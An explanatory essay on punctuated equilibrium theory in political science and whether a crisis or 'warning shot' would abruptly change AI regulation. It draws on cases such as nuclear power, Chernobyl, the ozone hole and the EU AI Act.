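# Punctuated equilibrium theory and the regulation of AI

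## What does punctuated equilibrium theory say, and how is it tested?

Punctuated equilibrium theory is a political science theory that most public policies barely change for years or decades and that a few then change a great deal in a short time, because governments can attend to few issues at once and political institutions resist change. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set it out in 1993 in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name from palaeontology. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that species in the fossil record appear in bursts that are sudden on a geological timescale and then stay almost unchanged for most of their existence, whereas biologists since Darwin had expected gradual change. Baumgartner and Jones borrowed this pattern, but their theory does not depend on the biology.

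Many people expect governments to do little about AI until a crisis and then to do a lot. They are relying on a version of punctuated equilibrium theory, usually without saying so. How much we should trust that expectation depends on what Baumgartner and Jones claimed and what kind of evidence supports it.

Baumgartner and Jones challenged incrementalism, the older view that officials cannot work through every option, so they slightly adjust last year's policy or budget. Incrementalism described periods of little change well, but it did little to explain large changes such as the creation of Medicare in 1965. They wanted one explanation for both the periods of little change and the large changes.

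### How policy stays still and how it moves

The explanation starts from the fact that people can think hard about only one or two things at a time, and a legislature has a similar limit. Governments cope by delegating thousands of issues to separate groups of specialists, who work on them simultaneously, while the president and Congress as a whole take up a handful, more or less one after another. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call the specialists' work parallel processing and the leaders' work serial processing, and they expect major change mostly when an issue passes from the specialists to the leaders.

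An issue left to specialists often comes under a policy monopoly, a small, stable group of officials, legislators and interests that controls policy on it. A policy image protects the group. This is a shared understanding of the issue, part fact and part emotional tone, and while everyone accepts it there is little to argue over. The textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how members maintain this situation by presenting the problem as solved, or as too dull or technical for outsiders. They also settle disputes among themselves, since appealing to anyone else would dilute their own influence. Institutions also slow change. A new American law has to get past committees, two chambers and a president, and opponents can block it at any of those points.

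*Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) treats the monopoly, the image and the institutional hurdles as joint sources of negative feedback, a process that counteracts disturbances and so keeps policy stable. Negative feedback is usually compared to a thermostat, which turns up the heat as the room cools. In politics, when one group pushes for a change, another pushes back, and policy ends up near where it started.

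Under positive feedback, by contrast, each change makes further change more likely. Baumgartner and Jones (2002), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, trace it to two habits of mind. The first is mimicking others. Donors give to candidates who already look like winners, and politicians who talk about the price of prescription drugs raise public concern about it, which gives them more reason to talk. The second is judging a complicated question by one or two of its aspects. A legislator who has always cared about both cheap electricity and safety may vote for nuclear reactors for years while thinking mainly about the electricity. If safety becomes prominent in the debate, the legislator can start voting against reactors without any change in values.

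A changed image also changes who takes part. A venue is any institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state, and people who lose in one venue have reason to try another. A regulator that sees pesticides as a farming matter will pay little attention to environmentalists, but a court or a health committee might hear them out. The newcomers usually want change, and their involvement makes the new image more respectable, which brings in more newcomers. The division of powers in American government therefore blocks most attempts at change but also provides many places to attempt it. A law or agency created in a burst of activity remains after the public has lost interest, and a new period of stability forms around it.

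Federal crime policy in the late 1960s is an example of such a burst. Until then the federal government had played a modest part in fighting crime. Baumgartner and colleagues recount in their 2006 essays that press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all began to move together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures stopped moving together and the issue returned to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues do not pick out one of the three as the main cause, because each reinforced the others. Their account therefore does not identify a variable that would give advance warning of the next burst.

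High attention is necessary for large policy change but does not guarantee it, because opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage. A burst of attention can build a policy monopoly if it is enthusiastic or break one if it is critical, and American nuclear power went through both.

### American nuclear power

Enthusiasm for nuclear power came in the 1950s. According to *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985), President Eisenhower created a private nuclear power industry when he signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), a book proposal, describes Americans of 1955 as sure that the atom would make electricity "too cheap to meter". They also associated nuclear power with cleaner air, jobs and independence from imported oil. Once the government had committed itself, the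 public and press paid less attention, and the details passed to the Atomic Energy Commission (the federal agency that both promoted and licensed reactors), certain congressional committees and the industry's own experts. Cairney estimates that this policy monopoly lasted more than twenty years.

Dissent among insiders helped to break it. From the late 1960s some nuclear scientists voiced doubts about safety, and environmentalists and local activists raised the same doubts at public hearings on reactor licences. In the 1970s negative press articles then began to outnumber positive ones. Meanwhile the issue reached more venues. More congressional committees took up the subject, and did so more critically. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licensing decisions that the commission had already made. States and local governments used planning law to delay construction.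 Policy changed through these venues, from expansion to tighter regulation.

The case is usually summarized as expert dissent followed by bad press, new venues and then new policy, but the dates fit this sequence only roughly. Congress passed the environmental act in 1969, just as press coverage was starting to turn negative, and did not write it with reactors particularly in mind, though opponents of nuclear power used it. According to the record, media tone and venues shifted together over about a decade, and most of the regulatory change came during and after that shift. Positive feedback should produce this pattern, but the pattern also makes it hard to show that one change caused another.

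The public image of nuclear power had turned negative, and the US industry had begun to decline, before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Baumgartner and Jones place the change in public conviction about two decades after 1955, so in the mid-1970s, and in Cairney's account companies commissioned no new plant after 1977. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* reports that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The accident fixed in the public mind a negative image that critics had spent ten years building. Baumgartner and Jones's 1993 book, as quoted by Cairney, calls such events "dramatic symbols of problems that are already rising to national attention". Beyer and colleagues nonetheless list the accident among the paradigm cases of an outside shock that directs mass attention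 to a problem. That is a fair claim about attention, but it gets the order wrong as an explanation of why nuclear policy changed.

Economics offers a rival explanation in which images play little part. The industry had serious problems with cost and competitiveness well before 1979, as the article on Three Mile Island also points out, and a paper for Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, argues that economics rather than politics largely explains the industry's later difficulties. The two explanations overlap, since lawsuits and new safety rules delay plants, which raises their cost. Still, the fall in reactor orders is weak evidence for the theory on its own. The hearings and court rulings are stronger evidence, because a utility might cancel a reactor because of poor economics, but a judge would not reopen its licence for that reason.

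### The general version

Baumgartner and Jones's 1993 book followed a small number of issues, including pesticides, smoking, auto safety and child abuse, and several of them had plainly been through an upheaval. A sceptic could say that they found punctuations because they looked at issues where punctuations had occurred. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) later made a partial concession to this criticism in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, acknowledging that they had developed the theory to explain change within specialist policy communities and that it was not a complete model of policy choice. They offered a more general model in its place.

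*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) develops the theory's premise that governments suffer from too much information. Agencies, lobbyists, scientists and journalists supply far more than policymakers have the attention to weigh. Jones and Baumgartner argue that officials ignore most signals about most issues, either because they are occupied with something else or because the prevailing image of the issue makes the signal seem irrelevant. The people in charge of pesticides, for example, cared about crop yields and filtered out environmental harm. While officials ignore a problem, it continues to develop, and the gap between the problem and the policy widens. When they do turn to it, they treat as urgent the kind of information they used to discount, and they try to make up for years of neglect at once. Jones and Baumgartner call this under-reaction followed by over-reaction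 disproportionate information processing. Incrementalists, by contrast, had implicitly assumed that officials respond to information in proportion, so that a slightly worse problem gets a slightly stronger policy.

Institutional friction, meaning the votes, procedures and agreement needed to turn new information into policy, makes it worse. The theory predicts that higher friction makes change rarer but larger, because more pressure has to build before policy changes. Earthquakes are the standard analogy. Baumgartner and colleagues also use a sandpile onto which grains fall slowly and steadily. Most of the resulting slides are small and a few are huge, but the grain that sets off a huge one is no bigger than the rest. If policy behaves this way, the size of the event just before a reform is a poor guide to the size of the reform.

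### The kurtosis test

To test this version of the theory, a researcher collects every yearly change in some government output, such as the budget of each programme, and examines how the changes are distributed. If officials respond in proportion to many separate pressures, the changes should form a normal, bell-shaped curve. The theory predicts many more tiny changes than in a normal curve, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones.

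The statistic for this is kurtosis. For *n* changes *x* with mean *m*, it is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance:

kurtosis = (Σ(*x* − *m*)⁴ / *n*) ÷ (Σ(*x* − *m*)² / *n*)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and political scientists who report "positive kurtosis" mean a value above 3. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean. This gives extreme values great weight, so a few very large changes among many tiny ones raise the kurtosis.

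Suppose that over twenty years a budget changes by +1% nine times, by −1% nine times, by +10% once and by −10% once. The mean change is zero. The variance is (18 × 1 + 2 × 100) / 20 = 10.9, the fourth moment is (18 × 1 + 2 × 10,000) / 20 = 1,000.9, and the kurtosis is 1,000.9 / 10.9², or about 8.4. A second budget, whose twenty changes split evenly between +3.3% and −3.3%, has the same variance, the ordinary measure of spread, but a kurtosis of 1. In the first budget, which is punctuated, two of the twenty years account for more than nine-tenths of the variance.

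Real budgets resemble the punctuated pattern. In their 2006 essays, Baumgartner and colleagues plotted yearly changes in American budget authority, corrected for inflation, for sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. The plot had a tall central peak, weak shoulders and long tails. Cairney reports that a normal curve would predict 15 to 20 outliers among the roughly 3,300 changes, but increases of more than 160% alone numbered 75. Some of those increases may well have been in small programmes, which can triple without adding much spending.

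Testing the claim about friction requires comparing processes in which action is easy with processes in which it is hard, so budget data alone are not enough. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, made this comparison with 15 American data sets. They ordered the data from inputs such as election results and stock market returns, where action is easiest, through stages of the policy process such as congressional hearings, to laws and budgets, where it is hardest. All 15 distributions had positive kurtosis, and punctuation grew more severe as collective action became harder. The design's weakness is that a share price differs from a federal budget in many ways besides friction, and that all the data came from one country with an unusually obstructive constitution.

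In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared early and late stages of policymaking within the United States, Belgium and Denmark, using several decades of data on government activity from more than one institution in each country. In all three, outputs became more punctuated further along the policy cycle; a parliamentary committee can turn to a new subject far more easily than a government can move money to it. The stage of the process made more difference than the country. Beyer and colleagues quote the conclusion: "No institutional design can do away with human cognitive limits". This result is the most useful evidence in the literature that the theory describes more than American checks and balances.

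Other researchers have since found the pattern nearly everywhere. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, list parliamentary questions, bills, executive orders, party platforms, laws, budgets and even protest demonstrations, and report that these are punctuated in every country studied. This breadth is impressive, but it also weakens the test. Protesters and stock traders don't need a committee vote or a president's signature to act, so formal friction cannot be the whole cause, and attention and mimicking must also matter a good deal. And if almost every series of human decisions has fat tails, finding another one adds little support for the theory. The ordering by friction, with fatter tails where friction is greater, is a more demanding test.

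A distribution can show that a few programmes out of hundreds will change enormously, but not which ones or when. Baumgartner and colleagues accept this in their 2006 essays. They call it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to specify the causal links behind every line of a national budget, so they test hypotheses about the shape of the whole distribution. Most recent work uses l-kurtosis, a variant of kurtosis that single extreme values distort less, but Workman and Thomas (2024) report a current debate over how well it measures the theory's underlying concept.

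### What shifts attention, and who does the shifting

Punctuated equilibrium theory relies on shifts of attention to explain policy change, so it should also explain what causes those shifts. Beyer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, call the literature "still somewhat vague" on this point. Scholars mostly borrow two concepts from the political scientist John Kingdon. Focusing events are sudden, striking events that draw attention to a problem, and policy windows are short periods in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Baumgartner and Jones argue instead that attention to an issue surges when images and venues change together, but this leaves open why images change when they do.

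Baumgartner and Jones's better reply is that it is unreasonable to demand predictions of particular cases. Nobody can predict the next Pokémon, they remark, but as long as children want the toys their friends have, anyone can predict that there will be crazes. More generally, when people copy one another, the kind of event that results is predictable but the particular instance is not. This is a respectable position, and seismologists accept a similar limit. But it means that the theory does not justify confidence that policy on a particular issue is about to change abruptly.

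Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, raises a different objection, arguing that the political version of punctuated equilibrium, like the biological one, describes how change happens but does not explain why. Gould always insisted that the biological theory described the pattern of evolution and proposed no new mechanism for it. Shockley's main example is the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time and resources in changing how others see a problem and in attaching a favoured solution to it. Policy entrepreneurs appear throughout Baumgartner and Jones's work, but Shockley argues that they have no causal role in it and that the theory would be the same without them. Shockley would fix this by using the entrepreneur from economics, who upsets an equilibrium in Joseph Schumpeter's theory and moves a market back towards one in Israel Kirzner's.

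Shockley cites a debate about tobacco policy as evidence. In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 American states reached a settlement with the tobacco industry, and in 2006 three scholars debated in one journal whether it was a punctuation. David Givel argued that it was not, because he found that policy in all 50 states from 1990 to 2003 still mainly favoured the industry. Robert Wood argued that it was, and called the settlement a tipping event. Worsham also considered it a punctuation, based on a much longer record, from 1945 to 2004, in which the old tobacco monopoly had been weakening since the Surgeon General's report of 1964. In Shockley's view, each scholar's explanation of what had happened came from outside the theory.

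The charge that the theory explains nothing is too strong. Mimicking and shifts of attention are causes, and the friction hypothesis is a causal prediction that held up in three countries. Shockley knows about the feedback mechanisms but replies that they are structural, so they explain the pace of policy change but not its substance. That narrower complaint seems logically right to me, because nothing in the model determines whether a burst of attention will lead to a strict law or a lenient one.

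## Can the theory predict when a crisis will change AI policy?

The expectation that a crisis will bring AI regulation rests on four premises:

1. AI policy is stuck.
2. A shocking event will seize the attention of the public and of governments.
3. That attention will break the deadlock.
4. The rules that follow will reduce the risk.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis would speed up international decisions, weaken vetoes and make cooperation look essential. It is less confident that the resulting rules would be good, because past crises have often produced some form of governance but have not reliably produced good governance. AI safety advocates usually call the kind of crisis they have in mind a "warning shot", meaning an event that makes extreme future risks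 visible without being a global catastrophe.

Punctuated equilibrium theory gives reason to expect that large changes in AI policy will be rare and abrupt. It does not predict when they will happen, what will trigger them or which direction policy will move, and the crisis argument depends on predicting at least the trigger and the direction.

### Is AI policy stuck in the way the theory describes?

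Wilkinson and colleagues describe a deadlock between states. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outside inspection of model weights and training, and many other countries want access to AI more than they want strict rules for it. This deadlock differs from a policy monopoly, which keeps an issue from getting much attention within one government. AI already gets a lot of attention, and rival governments disagree about it openly.

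The theory can still be extended to treaties. Every state can refuse to sign, so institutional friction is very high, and change should be rarer and larger than in domestic politics. But this is an extrapolation, because the studies of friction used national data such as budgets, laws and hearings. The theory has firmer support on domestic questions, such as whether Congress will continue to do little about AI and then do a lot.

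### Which events draw attention

Kingdon developed the ideas of the focusing event and the policy window in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics are three streams that run mostly independently, and a window opens when someone can join them. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought something else had to accompany it, such as an idea already in circulation or a similar event shortly before.

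Kingdon's account mainly explains why a particular proposal succeeds at a particular moment, and it requires that a proposal be ready. Baumgartner and Jones explain change mostly by shifts in policy images and venues, so their account depends less on a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues write that a punctuation can follow either a "mighty blow" or minor events that add up over a long time.

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Kingdon had counted symbols as focusing events too, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) proposes limiting the term to sudden, harmful and unexpected events that happen at a definite time and place. By this definition, the release of ChatGPT was not a focusing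 event, though some advocates call it a warning shot.

Birkland defines "potential" focusing events as rare events that cause harm or suggest that it could occur, affect a particular community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time. They are called potential because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until afterwards. Birkland has usually examined the two years after an event, and calls the theory "retrodictive". The crisis argument, however, requires recognising in advance what kind of AI incident governments will be unable to ignore.

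AI harms may also fit Birkland's definition poorly. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that after a cyberattack, people would see the blackouts and ransom demands first, and learn only much later, if ever, that the attackers had used AI. An engineered disease would spread faster than information about its origin. Near misses, such as a test that catches a dangerous model before release, rarely reach the national news. Harm to children might be the most likely exception because parents tolerate so little of it, but its cause can also be hard to prove. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told a conference in Dublin that governments acted on social media only after whistleblowers and internal company studies had supplied the evidence.

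Leicht seems too pessimistic about near misses, though, because a demonstration of what a model could do has been enough to get attention. Bracy also describes how governments around the world took notice in 2026 of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and how President Trump soon afterwards signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI.

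### From attention to law

High attention does not guarantee a large change or, according to Birkland, any change. After two students murdered classmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress could do little about most of these because the Constitution protects entertainment, local governments run schools, and the National Rifle Association blocked gun control. Congress therefore passed harsher penalties and more money for school security. After an AI disaster, legislators will probably also use the policy tools they already have, whether or not these fit the cause.

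Birkland now argues that a disaster at first widens the policy debate, although he once thought that it narrowed the debate by clarifying the problem. Everyone with a favourite proposal presents it as the answer, and the range narrows later as people realise which proposals are unaffordable, unconstitutional or politically impossible. Delay therefore helps defenders of existing policy, who can call quick action hasty and wait for the public to lose interest. They can also dispute what the event meant. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry told Congress that the safety systems had worked, and an AI company could say the same about any incident it managed to contain.

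### Which way policy moves

Even if a crisis produces a large change, the theory gives no reason to expect a safer result. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a punctuation as a jump to a higher or lower level of output. The direction depends on which policy image prevails and who has a proposal ready.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act. Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many of its provisions, perhaps most, for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work later and reported in 2004, so the main legal response came before the official findings. Deegan, in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, finds a different bias in disaster policy, which often pays for response and relief but neglects prevention.

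An AI crisis could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose a foreign group uses AI to shut down a power grid. If officials conclude that their country has fallen behind, they may remove restrictions on domestic developers. If they see the attack mainly as a national security matter, they may classify safety research or hand the most capable systems to the military. Each of these responses would be a punctuation, but safety advocates might regard all of them as defeats. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line. France took the German threat seriously in the 1930s, but it responded by building fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

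### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the ozone hole

Chernobyl is the favourite precedent for the argument that a crisis will change AI policy. A reactor there exploded in April 1986, fallout spread across Europe, and that September governments adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. Wilkinson and colleagues say that Cold War tensions had previously blocked such agreements. They partly credit the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gave governments a place to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty quickly.

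The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but the international response was only a non-binding action plan. The IAEA still existed and nobody doubted the cause. However, most of the damage was inside Japan, and the conventions that Chernobyl had prompted were already in force, so there was a less obvious gap to fill. Countries also responded differently, as Germany decided to close its reactors and the United States did not.

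Scientists warned about damage to the ozone layer long before the shock. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone, and the industry lobbied against regulation for the next decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the gases. By then the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont, which expected to profit from substitutes, had come to support regulation. The hole made the problem urgent when most of the groundwork for an agreement was already done.

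Five conditions help to explain why some shocks led to treaties and others did not:

- an institution that already had the expertise and standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crossed borders
- governments whose interests pointed the same way
- a solution that was ready to use

These conditions overlap a good deal with Kingdon's streams but add a venue. Covid-19 met some of them, since the harm was global and the World Health Organization existed, but countries disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The pandemic agreement of 2025 took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States. An AI disaster today would probably cross borders, but its cause might be unclear, the US and China are rivals, and no body for AI has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986.

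People who write about AI return to these cases because they are famous and well documented. The cases are not a sample of all disasters, so the conditions are only a plausible interpretation of a few cases. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose their three main cases, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19, to illustrate different kinds of response. WannaCry may be the most similar to a likely AI incident. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost perhaps $8 billion. By their account, it strengthened national cybersecurity agencies and helped clarify norms for states. That is a much smaller response than the two treaties that followed Chernobyl.

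*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) is a broader test, and its results are even less encouraging. It found a very weak and slightly negative relationship between exposure to natural hazards and changes in how 85 countries scored their own progress in reducing disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. It measured exposure by the number of floods, storms and other natural hazards, and by the deaths, people affected and economic losses, all relative to each country's long-term average. Chile and Japan, for example, are both rich countries that had suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none.

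Governments may score their own work too generously, and average scores on a five-point scale can hide a large change in a single law. Natural hazards are also more familiar than an AI disaster would be. Still, these scores are the best available check on the hand-picked cases, and they do not support the idea that a worse disaster reliably brings a better policy. This is consistent with punctuated equilibrium theory, in which the size of the trigger is a poor predictor of the size of the reform.

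### Should advocates wait for a warning shot?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for a warning shot, partly because it means hoping that people will die. They also think that relying on one would not work. If an AI system in charge of intensive care equipment killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers might look for explanations that protect their clients, and most people might have moved on by the time investigators established the cause. The campaigners conclude that an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean, and that advocates should spend their time persuading the public now.

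Others answer the campaigners with punctuated equilibrium theory. They argue that policy seems to move in bursts, so advocates should prepare for windows of opportunity, which can open without a disaster. They would have advocates keep finished proposals ready, build relationships with officials, and avoid losing credibility by making demands that have no chance yet. The campaigners accept most of this. The two sides still disagree mainly about how to divide effort between persuading the public and preparing for officials' sudden interest. The history of nuclear power supports the campaigners on one point, since its critics had done their persuading before the Three Mile Island accident.

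*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the opening essay of a series on AI policy after a crisis, argues for preparing proposals before a crisis occurs. The US Treasury had drafted a three-page plan months before the 2008 financial collapse, and that plan set the terms of the bank bailout. A 2022 law requiring companies to report cyberattacks drew heavily on the work of a federal commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing for an AI crisis in the same way, by drafting treaties, agreeing on limits for unacceptable risks, and giving government AI safety institutes formal powers to use in a crisis.

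These examples are persuasive evidence of where the text of crisis laws comes from. They are weaker evidence of any given draft's chances, because they start from laws that passed and trace their origins, and nobody has counted the drafts that remain unused. The essay also concedes that in all its examples the law grew out of relationships inside government, which outside advocates do not have. The cyberattack law passed more than a year after the hack, so policy windows can last longer than Kingdon's readers tend to assume.

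Leicht accepts that shocks can help but thinks advocates rely on them too much. The event that finally brings AI into mainstream politics might be a deepfake that causes a stock market panic, or a wave of layoffs. Unions, employers and people who work on present-day harms would then lead the debate, and specialists in catastrophic risk might have little say. Leicht also expects the first shock to matter most, because politicians will have taken positions and written laws by the second. Kingdon and Birkland suggest otherwise, arguing that a disaster that looks like a fluke on its own can look like part of a trend when another soon follows, as when anthrax letters followed the September 11 attacks within weeks. Both views could be right if early events shape what people argue about and repetition makes the issue seem more urgent. In either case, Leicht's practical advice still applies, which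 is to get better at quickly identifying whether AI caused a given harm and to form alliances with the groups that a different kind of crisis would make influential.

In August 2026 some advocates argued that AI policy could change without a disaster. They said that concern about AI had grown quickly that year without one, and that job losses or less harmful incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could raise it enough to change policy. They also rejected the usual comparisons with disasters such as Chernobyl, arguing that politicians could wait for those because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill everyone, including politicians. They added that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

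The theory gives this argument some support, because small events can add up to a punctuation. The comparison with nuclear weapons gives it less, because governments that understood what an atomic bomb could do raced to build one, and the first serious proposals for international control came after Hiroshima and failed. Critics also doubt that logic alone will move people, since most beliefs about danger are emotional, though some think a vivid fictional scenario could have the same effect as a real event.

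### How to tell whether a punctuation has happened

Almost any outcome can seem to confirm the theory, because a law that follows a crisis can be explained as a punctuation the crisis caused, and the absence of one as a sign that friction was too strong. Deciding beforehand what to measure helps avoid this problem. Three of the measures, attention, policy image and venue, come from the theory's account of positive feedback. The fourth, binding output, is the policy change that the theory is meant to explain.

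Birkland measures attention by counting bills introduced, witnesses called before Congress, and newspaper and television stories. Polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem can also measure it. A rise in attention with no new policy is compatible with the theory, but a major new AI law that passed while attention stayed flat would count against it.

Researchers can measure AI's policy image by coding whether news stories and hearings treat AI mainly as an economic opportunity, a race with China, a danger to children or a threat to human survival, and whether the tone is favourable. If policy changed drastically while the mix of subjects and the tone stayed the same, the theory would be wrong about the cause of the change.

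The evidence on venue is a list of the committees, agencies, courts, states and international bodies that claim authority over AI, with the dates when they began to use it. The theory predicts that newcomers will help make the new policy. It would count against the theory if the officials who made the old policy also made the new one, with nobody else involved.

**Binding output** means laws, budgets and legal authority. Voluntary commitments, speeches and summit declarations do not count, however many there are. A federal law that overrides (preempts) state laws counts, even if it leaves AI companies with fewer rules than before. A steady series of medium-sized changes, each roughly in proportion to new evidence of risk, would be evidence against the theory and for incrementalism.

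The theory would also face a problem if attention, image and venue all shifted and stayed that way but no binding change followed. Its defenders could always reply that friction was still delaying the change, so the test needs a time limit. Birkland's two years is a reasonable limit for a national government, but treaties may need longer.

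## Did ChatGPT's release produce a sudden change in AI policy?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the two-year limit borrowed from Birkland ended in late November 2024. During those two years, politicians in many countries began to talk much more about AI, but binding policy changed less. When ChatGPT was released, European legislators had been working on their main AI law since 2021, and China had just finished a set of rules on synthetic content. The most important American measure lasted less than fifteen months.

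### Was there an equilibrium to disrupt?

A punctuation interrupts a period of stability, and AI policy had probably not settled into one by 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when members introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills. AI had no established community of specialists, no settled coalitions and no institution clearly responsible for it. Advocates could therefore choose whether to present a bill as a matter of insurance or criminal justice, for example, and they tended to avoid fields where the parties were already fighting. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping.

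Their evidence comes from a survey and four case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, which probably makes agreement look more common than it was. But other research also suggests that the field has little structure. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills up to 2022 that found no sign of states copying one another's laws. So mimicry, one source of positive feedback, was apparently missing before ChatGPT.

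The federal government had a fairly consistent view of AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded the problems, proposals and events in 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Most of the events and statistics concerned economic benefits or competition with other countries. The documents often mentioned ethics, but frequently as a means to commercial ends. For example, they recommended trustworthy AI because consumers would be more willing to adopt it. They also called for public participation but gave most of the concrete tasks to experts in industry and government.

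Before ChatGPT, AI therefore had a policy image, roughly that it was a source of growth and national strength, but no policy monopoly protected that image. This can be consistent with punctuated equilibrium theory, since AI in 2022 may have been more like nuclear power in the early 1950s, before its policy monopoly formed, than like nuclear power in the 1970s.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem for measurement. In a field with almost no law, any first statute is a huge change relative to what came before. A series of many zeros and a few first laws will have high kurtosis whatever caused those laws.

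### Has anyone applied the theory to AI?

Few published studies apply punctuated equilibrium theory to AI regulation by name, and none seems to have run the kurtosis test on AI laws, budgets or hearings. Two papers from 2026 have the phrase in their titles but are about AI technology rather than its regulation. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, divide AI development since 1943 into five eras separated by rapid transitions. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) uses the term to describe how sudden advances interrupt long-standing performance benchmarks.

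In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that the UK government changed its approach to AI after the generative models of late 2022 and early 2023 set off talk of a threat to humanity. Punctuated equilibrium theory describes the same order, in which a new image of an issue is followed by new policy, although Cheung uses a different framework that emphasises the role of ideas. The best-known British results were an international summit and a safety institute, neither of which placed binding duties on companies.

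In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They found preliminary evidence that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. If this is right, an issue can become prominent in the press without getting the attention of political leaders, which the theory says large policy changes usually need.

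### The European Union

The political scientist Ronit Justo-Hanani asked in 2022 whether European AI regulation was a major change or an incremental reform. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, published nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, is a strong candidate for a major change. It set out binding rules for AI across most of the economy, where the EU had previously relied on voluntary ethics guidelines.

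The proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk, so software that screens job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which thousands of different products can build on. It is often said that ChatGPT exposed the gap, but Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives a chronology in which others had found it earlier:

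- In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation.
- In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment.
- During 2022 France, the next chair, advanced a proposal for separate rules.
- In late 2022 the Council agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations.
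- In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules for foundation models, the large models underlying many products.
- In December 2023 negotiators combined the two positions.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, which was too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much. ChatGPT more plausibly influenced the Parliament's version and the final deal. Under the final rules, most providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Uuk concludes that ChatGPT made a known problem impossible for politicians to ignore. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these rules, and so has an interest in presenting them as a successful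 adaptation, but the dates support that account.

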